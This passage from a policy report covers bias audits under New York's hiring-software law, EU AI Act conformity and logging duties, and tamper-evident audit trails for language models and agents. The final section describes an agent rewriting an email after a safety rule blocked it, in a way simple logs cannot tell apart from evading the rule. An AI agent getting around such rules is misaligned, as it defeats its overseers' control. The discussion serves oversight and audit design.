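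It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law, but the figures do not show this. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

1. The employer doesn't use such a tool.
2. It uses one but has not heard of the law.
3. It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
4. It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the result.
5. It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
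6. It sends notices by email or post.
7. It has posted the documents where nobody can find them.

Some of these cases are breaches and others are legal, but outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The term describes what the public can know, not a separate legal status. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a non-compliance rate because nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers.

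The replies from employers suggest that the third reason is common. Of the 26 that completed the researchers' survey, 23 thought the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its software. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

In interviews for a companion study, several auditing firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit showing impact ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. Employers may withhold audits to save money. At $1,500 a day, the fines for a year of non-compliance come to at most $547,500 if the city counts it as a single violation, whereas a discrimination lawsuit supported by the employer's own published figures could cost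 much more. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish.

If employers hide bad results, the published ones will look better than the market as a whole. Only nine of the 386 ratios the students found were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for the companion study believed that many, perhaps most, of the tools on sale would fall below that figure. Wright and colleagues think selective publication is a likely explanation but cannot prove it. Their sample also leaned towards employers that hire graduates, who may encounter different software from people applying for warehouse or restaurant work.

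### An audit of the audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each for one tool and type of job. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had posted one. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old results disappeared. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023.

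In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure and the nine out of 386 measure different things. A full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for combinations of the two), and one low ratio is enough to include the audit in the 53%. All the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, and none involved sex alone. This supports the city's decision to require the combinations.

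Many audits lacked basic information. The date when the employer first used the tool is compulsory, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of audits. They could not identify the job in 62%. More than half (54%) reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rule requires. Auditors evidently disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the highest rate.

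Missing answers from applicants were a larger problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Where the numbers were available, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could have been. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that applicants with missing answers had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share was 28%.

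A few audits used data with little connection to real applicants. Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and DCWP has set no standard for test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. However, only 16% of reports used test data, and three-quarters used data from real applicants.

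Pooling data from several employers made even the posted audits hard to interpret. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies that used HireVue's video interview software contained many identical figures, so they probably shared an underlying analysis. This can be lawful, but readers usually could not tell how much of an employer's own data, if any, was in its audit.

One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditing firm gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

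### The Comptroller's audits

Before enforcement of Local Law 144 began, New York State's Comptroller audited the city's own use of AI. The audit concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI and that agencies had developed their own incomplete approaches (City & State, 2023). In December 2025 the Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers.

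The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law. DCWP would still have to investigate whether the 17 were breaches, but so large a gap is hard to attribute to differences of judgement.

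DCWP otherwise relied on complaints. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the city council in the department's defence in June 2025 that it had not received a significant number of complaints. Because most of the test calls did not reach DCWP, a low number of complaints is weak evidence of whether employers were obeying the law.

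Better call handling would solve only part of this. DCWP asks that complaints include the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either. Employers that ignore the law entirely are therefore the least likely to face a usable complaint.

Mayuga also explained why enforcement was weak. The department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination, and the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law. It therefore took what Mayuga called an "education-first approach" and met with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups. This is a fair way to introduce an unfamiliar rule, but two years later Gerchick and colleagues still knew of no enforcement action.

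### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could help officials judge whether the law covers a tool, because an official who watches a recruiter at work can see how much the tool's score affects the decision.

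The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to its clients, describes his first ten months. The mayor has given DCWP more money and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. Decisions made by algorithms are among Levine's early priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their hiring tools now. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

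It is unclear whether any of this has led to a fine under Local Law 144. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving DCWP no authority to investigate on its own initiative, but WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power covers hiring software, DCWP could demand to know why an employer considers itself exempt, which applicants and researchers cannot do.

The city is still collecting basic facts. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools and other algorithms affect employees. The city's own systems have similar gaps. Another state audit, described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), acknowledged progress on definitions and guidance but found that city agencies self-report their AI tools and that some risk assessments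 are voluntary.

### A narrow rule that outsiders can check

Critics of the law object that an impact ratio measures too little. Software that scored applicants at random would be useless for choosing staff, but its ratios would be close to 1, given enough applicants. Gerchick and colleagues also cite research showing that examining one tool in isolation can be misleading, since applicants often go through several. If women have a ratio of 0.85 at each of two stages, both audits look acceptable, but the combined ratio is 0.72.

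Despite their findings, Wright and colleagues defend the law as a first step. They think its main benefit is that it makes employers measure what their software does, discuss the results and consider whether they need it. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools may not reduce discrimination, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

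The fixed formula also lets outsiders show where employers and auditors have fallen short, even though Local Law 144 requires much less than a full assessment of a hiring tool. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 possible problems because the rule lists what a company must publish. Gerchick and colleagues could show how much the missing answers matter because auditors must report how many there are. Canadian departments have no agreed standard for their bias tests, so a critic there has nothing to recalculate.

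Wright and colleagues suggest adding a pass mark to the law, though they admit that any figure would be arbitrary. A pass mark alone could make matters worse, since an employer with a low ratio would have even more reason to decide that the law did not apply. They consider it more important to reduce employers' discretion over whether the law applies, by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool. If the law had both this wider coverage and a register, an inspector could check whether an employer missing from the register was breaking the law or had no such software.

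## Records and conformity checks under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It turned several ideas from the 2019 ethics guidelines, including traceability, into legal duties. Its most detailed rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider has to document how it built the system, make sure the system can keep logs, and complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the law's requirements. For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

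These duties do not apply yet, so there is no evidence of how well the checks work. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

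### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and product law already requires an outside body to assess that product. Other systems are high-risk if their intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system.

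A system in one of these areas is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. Software that ranks applicants would not, because it uses personal data to evaluate people. The Act calls this profiling and always treats it as high-risk in these areas. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must record its assessment before launch.

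### From design to launch

Suppose a software company builds a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview. The company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

| Step | Article | Record | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | 9 | Risks, tests and countermeasures | 10 years, in the technical documentation |
| Choose data | 10 | Origin, preparation, gaps and possible bias | 10 years, in the technical documentation |
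| Describe the system | 11, Annex IV | Technical documentation | 10 years |
| Build in logging | 12 | Automatic record of events | 6 months |
| Organise the company | 17 | Quality management policies and procedures | 10 years |
| Check conformity | 43 | Certificate, if an outside body takes part | 10 years |
| Declare conformity | 47 | Signed declaration | 10 years |
| Register | 49 | Entry in an EU database | None stated |
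| Assess effects on rights | 27 | Impact assessment by some deployers | None stated |
| Use the system | 26 | Logs under the deployer's control | 6 months |
| Monitor it | 72 | Monitoring plan | 10 years, in the technical documentation |
| Report serious incidents | 73 | Report to the authority | None stated |

Risk management continues for as long as the system exists. Under Article 9 (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The software company might identify the risk that the program has learned from past hiring to prefer men, and the risk that busy recruiters will reject everyone outside the top 20 without reading their CVs.

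The company must test the program before launch, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Suppose the company requires women's selection rate to be at least 90% of men's. If the program selects 12% of men and 10% of women, women's rate is only 83% of men's, so the program fails the company's test, although it would pass the American four-fifths rule. The Act sets no figure, so a competitor could choose a threshold of 75% and pass with the same program. An inspector can at least question that choice, because the threshold is written down.

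Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which European privacy law protects strictly. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data if no other data will do and they restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 extended this permission to deployers, so the supermarket chain could also run such a test, though the regulation doesn't require it to.

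The technical documentation must be ready before the system goes on the market. Annex IV requires it to include the main design choices and the reasons for them, any trade-offs, the origin of the training data, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. These are the things a bank would find hardest to recover if it wanted to reconstruct an old lending model. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to provide.

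Article 12 sets general requirements for logs, which must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, the article adds a minimum list: when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. It has no such list for hiring software, so the provider largely decides which events are relevant. The article also does not expressly require logs to show whether they were later edited.

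*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The supermarket's log might show that the program placed an applicant 21st and that a recruiter rejected her, but not whether the recruiter read her CV or knew that overruling the ranking was allowed. A log that recorded these things would be more useful in a dispute, though it would also put the recruiters under closer surveillance.

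Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data, changes, incident reports and record-keeping. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. This fills a gap in ALTAI, which a team could complete without naming a responsible person.

### Ten years for the file, six months for the log

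The ten-year period starts when the system goes on the market. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, though other laws may change this period.

Suppose the supermarket rejects a woman in January 2028, and in September she hears from a former employee that the program ranked women lower. An authority could still read how the company chose its training data and the results of its tests. But if the supermarket kept its logs only for the minimum period, it would have deleted the record of her ranking in July. The authority could investigate whether the program tends to discriminate, but would find it much harder to establish what happened in her case.

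A six-month minimum is still better than no set period, as in ALTAI. A longer minimum would help people who discover a problem late, but it would mean storing more personal data about people the chain never hired.

### Two routes of conformity assessment

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) distinguishes internal from third-party conformity assessment. The internal route, which the Act calls internal control, has three steps under Annex VI:

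1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements on risk, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and so on.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system match the documentation.

The internal route to conformity assessment involves no outside examiner. In the third-party route, a notified body, which is an organisation approved by a national authority, assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, ask for more tests or run its own, and examine the model if other checks are not enough to establish conformity. If it refuses a certificate, the provider may not sell the system.

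| System | Who assesses it before launch |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, benefits, policing, migration, justice and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied official standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

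When a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs outside assessment, a public regulator carries it out instead of a notified body.

The ranking program falls in the first row, so the software company does its own conformity check and, for now, cannot be required to use an outside assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43* allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to these uses later. When deciding, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

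A notified body is more independent than the provider's own staff, but the provider normally chooses and pays it. This arrangement worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat. A notified body has more to lose, however, because the authority that approved it can withdraw the approval.

The 2026 Regulation clarified that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. For example, if the law on lifts lets a manufacturer that follows official standards assess its own product, the manufacturer keeps that option, provided it also follows official standards for all the AI requirements. Machinery is no longer covered by this system. The Commission will instead add AI requirements under the separate law on machinery, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

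A system needs a new assessment after any substantial modification. If the software company changed its program to also score video interviews, it would almost certainly have to repeat the assessment. Changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, even if the program continues to learn in use. This makes sense for routine updates, but it also gives companies a reason to describe their plans as broadly as possible.

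### Declaration and registration

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the system, and adds the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles. It also registers itself and the system in an EU database. Most entries are public, but those for policing and migration go into a restricted section. Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register, and they may not use one that its provider has not registered.

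Providers that rely on the exception for low-risk tasks must also register. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 kept this duty, which it describes as crucial for public accountability, but shortened the entry. The provider no longer has to summarise why the system is not high-risk or list the countries where it sells the system. It must still state the system's purpose and which condition of the exception it relies on. Authorities, but not the public, can request the full assessment.

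Even the shortened entry would have helped in New York, where outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the hiring law. In Europe, a journalist could look up a hiring program and see that its provider claims it performs only a narrow procedural task. If the provider advertises that the program finds the best candidates, the journalist has a reason to complain to the authority. However, a provider that never registers is as hard to find as a New York employer that posts nothing.

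### What the employer has to do

Under Article 26, the supermarket chain must follow the provider's instructions, make sure the data it enters are relevant, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must tell applicants that it uses the program. Before using AI on its existing staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it must tell them and their representatives. If the chain has reason to think the program endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and notify the provider and the authority.

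The Dutch officials who checked childcare claims could see that the model had selected a file but not why. The Act addresses this by requiring the provider to design the program so that people can interpret and overrule its output, and the deployer to appoint someone able to do so. The chain decides whether that person has time to question the ranking.

The chain does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires one only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that used the same ranking program would have to describe, before first use, whom the program affects, what harm it might cause, who oversees it and how people can complain. It would also have to send the result to the authority and publish a summary in the EU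 database. This is a considerable gap because private employers hire most workers.

The European Union also made these assessments easier in 2026. A deployer can refer to or copy parts of the data protection assessment that privacy law often already requires, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, will provide a questionnaire. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a data protection assessment may contain little about harms unrelated to the handling of personal data, such as those caused by a confusing appeal procedure.

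An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If the chain cancels its subscription and uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs instead, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Article 25 then gives the chain all the provider's duties, including the technical documentation and the conformity assessment. The chatbot's maker normally has to help by supplying documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the chain would have to document a model it knows almost nothing about. It would be sensible not to use the chatbot for hiring, but a store manager may not know about the rule.

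### Monitoring and serious incidents

After launch, the software company has to collect and analyse data on how its program performs, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Act originally called for a compulsory template for this plan, but the 2026 Regulation replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies can therefore adapt their plans more easily, but authorities will find it harder to compare them.

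The provider must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by the ranking program would count. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death.

Discrimination is harder to notice than a death, and may only become visible when someone compares hundreds of applications. The supermarket has those applications and the software company knows how the program works, so each may miss the problem on its own. How well the incident rules work will therefore depend heavily on whether monitoring plans require deployers to send the software company results for each group.

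Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that supervise most systems, accept complaints from anyone and can demand the technical documentation and logs. The AI Office normally supervises the ranking program instead if the same company or corporate group made both the program and the general-purpose model behind it. It can inspect offices, order a company to preserve documents and appoint outside auditors. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights are the most likely to recognise discrimination, but since the 2026 amendments they can obtain the records only through the market surveillance authority, unless another law lets them ask the company directly.

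### Technical standards and ISO/IEC 42001

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data without defining either. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

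The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested harmonised standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which the Commission announced on 19 October.

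EN 18286 covers the procedures that Article 17 requires. A company can follow the standard and have a careful procedure for bias testing, yet still sell a biased program, because the standard sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable.

The effect of this gap depends on the type of system. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if official standards or specifications cover the requirements for the system itself. EN 18286 does not cover them, so these providers would have to use a notified body if the high-risk rules applied today. The company with the ranking program would assess itself either way, but it would have no standard to measure the program against.

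Many companies already use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* describes as the standard for AI management systems. It dates from 2023 and applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. An outside certifier can confirm that the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks. The main difference from EN 18286 is that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the organisation considerable freedom to set its own objectives, while EN 18286 starts from the duties in the Act and the risks to the people affected.

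An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can do that. A certified company will still have many of the procedures it needs and can adapt them, but a buyer should not conclude from the certificate that a particular product complies with the AI Act.

The people who write the remaining standards will settle questions that affect the public, such as how to test a hiring program for bias. Outsiders find this work hard to follow. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the process more open.

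### Should providers check themselves?

Under internal control, the provider decides whether its own program is fit to sell. Its staff may overlook a weakness because they share the designers' assumptions or a launch date is close. Self-assessment under the Act is stricter than ALTAI because the provider signs a declaration and can be fined, though the threat of a fine deters providers only if someone is likely to discover a breach. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

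The defence of self-declared conformity comes from product safety law. Since the 1980s the EU has let manufacturers of most ordinary products declare conformity themselves. The law sets the essential requirements, standards explain how to meet them, and authorities take unsafe products off the market. Outside bodies examine mainly the riskier products. This spares thousands of harmless products a long wait for approval and leaves responsibility with the manufacturer, who knows the product best.

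According to its preamble, the AI Act limits the role of professional certifiers "at least in an initial phase" partly because they have experience with product safety but little with the other risks of AI, such as discrimination. A certifier who could not recognise a biased ranking program would add cost and give false reassurance.

This is a good argument for starting with internal control but a weaker one for keeping it, because faults in hiring software are harder to notice and to test for than faults in a kettle. A kettle that gives electric shocks soon attracts complaints, whereas an applicant who ranks 21st never learns what the program did with other people's CVs. A laboratory can also buy a kettle and test it against a detailed standard, while an authority that examines the ranking program needs records from two companies and does not yet have a harmonised standard for bias.

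Product safety law also relies on authorities that check products after sale. When the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, it cited delays in setting up these national authorities and the missing standards. New York's city agency missed most of the possible problems that state auditors later found, which suggests that setting up authorities will not be enough. European authorities will have far better records, but they will need staff who can interpret them. If the authorities inspected a random sample of self-assessed systems each year, the Commission would also learn how reliable internal control is, which it needs to know before deciding whether to extend outside assessment.

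### What the postponement changed

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The new dates formally apply only to the rules on classification, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment, registration and incidents still apply from August 2026, but they have little effect until the law classifies systems as high-risk.

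In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the reform from the perspective of those who find the Act too demanding, arguing that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. The main records are indeed all still required, and a company that considered them excessive in 2025 will still do so in 2027.

The delay has a lasting effect because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the amending Regulation, one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model. If the software company sells its first copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged program without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that starts two days later needs one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any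 case, but there is no such deadline for systems intended for private employers.

More systems therefore qualify for the exemption with each extra month before the start date. The exemption may not last long in practice, since companies update their software often and a significant redesign would end it. But the provider is the first to judge whether a change is significant, and a company that wants to avoid the paperwork has a reason to call every update minor. An authority that doubted that label would need to compare the old and new versions, using documentation that the Act did not require the company to write.

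## Audit trails for language models and agents

An audit trail is a chronological record of what happened to a system and who authorised it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes a shared form of audit trail for these models. It records technical events, such as a training run, and human decisions, such as an approval to launch, in one file that reveals later edits. The EU AI Act does not expressly require logs to reveal edits. The paper includes a small open-source program that demonstrates the idea, but no tests of whether the audit trail helps anyone investigate a complaint.

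### Why a release document goes out of date

A model card covers one version of a model. A bank's chatbot can behave differently a month after release, even with the same model, if someone has rewritten its instructions or connected it to a new product database. According to *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), a change in an agent's policy documents, permissions or users may also change what it does. If a customer complains in August, an accurate model card from February may therefore describe a different system from the one she used.

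The missing information often exists, but according to Ojewale and colleagues, it is scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads. The engineering tools may record every setting of a training run but often leave out who approved a change and why.

Occasional audits are poorly suited to fast-changing agents, which need continuous monitoring. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) compared thirteen audit frameworks, including ALTAI and SMACTR, and found that they relied on documents and lacked such monitoring. Lupo and colleagues propose an automated alternative modelled on computer security, which did well in their comparison, but they designed both the framework and the benchmark.

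### What the trail contains

The proposal covers a model's whole life cycle. A bank that buys a model would rely on the supplier for the audit trail in the first row of this table and keep its own from the second row onwards.

| Stage | What software records | What a person decides and records |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Data sources, filtering, dataset versions, training settings | Whether to start training, exceptions for particular data, terms of release |
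| Choice of model | Name, version, supplier, licence limits | Intended and excluded uses, who owns the project |
| Adaptation | Dataset and code versions, settings, a digital fingerprint of the new model | Whether the team may use the data |
| Evaluation | Results, tests used, known limits | Whether the system is ready, for what use and on what conditions |
| Deployment | Time, place, model version, instructions, tools, safety filters, share of users | Whether to go live, who may change the system or switch back |
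| Use | Time and amount of use, triggered filters, signs of drift, incidents | Whether to repair, restrict or suspend the system |

The human decisions take three forms. An approval permits a step, and a risk waiver allows a departure from the normal rules for a limited time or purpose. An attestation states that something is true, such as that the company has a licence for its data. Each entry records the responsible person, the reasons, the scope and any conditions.

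A name in an audit trail does not prove that the person approved the decision. In the demonstration program, staff type their approvals into a form that asks for the name of the decision's owner. The design makes digital signatures optional, and without one, an engineer in a hurry could enter the risk officer's name. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), who built a similar system for agents, recommend a signature that ties the approver to the specific action.

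The software has three layers:

- Capture: small pieces of code, called emitters, sit inside the tools that engineers already use. One plugs into Hugging Face's training software and writes an entry when training starts, when the software tests the model and when training ends. Another handles traffic to the running model and records when each question arrived, along with a fingerprint of the question and of the answer.
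- Store: the program adds each entry to the end of a file and never rewrites earlier ones.
- Use: an investigator can search the entries, check the file for edits and export a selection.

All entries share the same identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an investigator can list in order everything that happened to one chatbot. An industry could also add its own rules, such as requiring approval before any launch, and a program could then flag an unapproved launch the same day. But the proposal does not oblige anyone to read the trail or act on it, so the bank would still need what Bovens calls a forum.

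### How linked records reveal an edit

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. The demonstration program uses SHA-256, a standard method that turns text of any length into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code. Each entry contains the previous entry's hash, and the program includes that hash when it calculates the new one, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

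A much simpler formula shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new record and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 0. The table applies this formula to four invented bank records.

| Record | Number | Original hash | Hash if 31 becomes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bank trains its mortgage assistant on 40 thousand conversations | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2. Test finds 31 unsuitable recommendations in 500 answers | 31 | 11 | 83 |
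| 3. Risk committee approves a launch to 10% of customers | 10 | 87 | 91 |
| 4. Engineers launch with version 4 of the instructions | 4 | 13 | 41 |

The second hash is 11 because 7 × 40 + 31 = 311. Suppose a manager changes 31 to 3 to make the test look better. An auditor who recalculates the hash gets 83, finds 11 in the file and knows that something is wrong with record 2. The manager could replace the 11 with 83, but record 3 still contains 11 as the previous hash. Correcting that changes the hash of record 3, which then no longer matches the previous hash in record 4.

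A manager with full control of the file could recalculate all the hashes to the end. The forged chain would then be consistent, and only someone who had kept the original final hash, 13, would notice that it is now 41. The bank therefore needs to send its latest hash regularly to somebody it does not control, such as an auditor or a public timestamping service. The comparable log described in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also relies on an outside copy to detect a complete rewrite.

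The two-digit formula is far too weak for real use because changing 31 to 131 would produce the same hash, 11. SHA-256 has so many possible values that a forger should not be able to find such a match in practice.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last event because there was no later record to check it against. Sealing the events in batches of 100 made these changes detectable too. The testers also created a second, internally consistent version of the log, which they could detect only by comparing it with externally stored hashes. Ojewale and colleagues say that checking the chain would also show whether someone had removed the end of the trail, but with a plain chain this is true only if the auditor has a later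 record or hash to compare it with.

Hashes also cannot show that a record was true or that the trail is complete. If the engineer originally enters 3 instead of 31, the chain protects the false number. If someone changes the instructions directly on the server and no emitter detects the change, the trail still lists version 4. Automatic capture makes false entries harder to create, and special hardware can prove that the approved logging code is running. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this hardware as future work but acknowledge that it would not guarantee a complete log.

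### A disputed mortgage answer

One of the proposal's examples is BankGPT, a mortgage assistant. A customer follows its advice and later learns that the product does not suit her income. The details here are invented and continue the four records above. The committee approved the assistant in February to explain mortgages but not to recommend one. The customer used it on 4 May and complained in August.

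1. The bank searches for conversations on 4 May. The customer saved hers, so the bank calculates the hash of the answer and finds the same hash in the trail. This confirms the wording, provided that her copy is exact to the character.
2. It looks up what was running that day. The model was the one from February, but engineers had switched to version 5 of the instructions on 20 April.
3. It compares the two versions. Version 5 tells the assistant to suggest a suitable product.
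4. It looks for an approval or waiver covering this change and finds none.
5. It reads the February test and learns that the committee had approved the launch although 31 answers in 500 contained unsuitable recommendations.

The bank now has specific questions for the engineer who changed the instructions and for the committee. Without the trail, it might have spent weeks finding out which version was live.

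The bank does not know why the assistant gave this answer. The new instructions are the most obvious explanation, but the assistant had already made unsuitable recommendations in February under the old ones. The bank could ask the assistant the same question many times under the old and new instructions and compare how often it gives bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their cause.

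PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses bear the cost of made-up answers from their chatbots. A bank that keeps a good audit trail may therefore be preserving evidence against itself, which gives it a reason to record less unless a law or contract requires more.

### Agents that act through tools

BankGPT also looks up interest rates and eligibility rules in the bank's product catalogue. If the catalogue was wrong on 4 May, the assistant may have followed its instructions correctly and still given a wrong answer. The proposed trail would show that the assistant was connected to the catalogue, but its list of events does not include individual lookups or their results.

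In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) criticise the proposal for following the life of a model, whereas an agent also calls tools, passes tasks to other agents and tries again when something fails. They describe an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. A simple log records these two actions but omits that a safety rule blocked the first draft, that the agent rewrote it and that a human approved the second version. An auditor who sees only the simple log cannot tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the rule.

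A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. For example, if every payment needs prior approval but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied, no matter how many payments are logged. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment that replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks such rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times.

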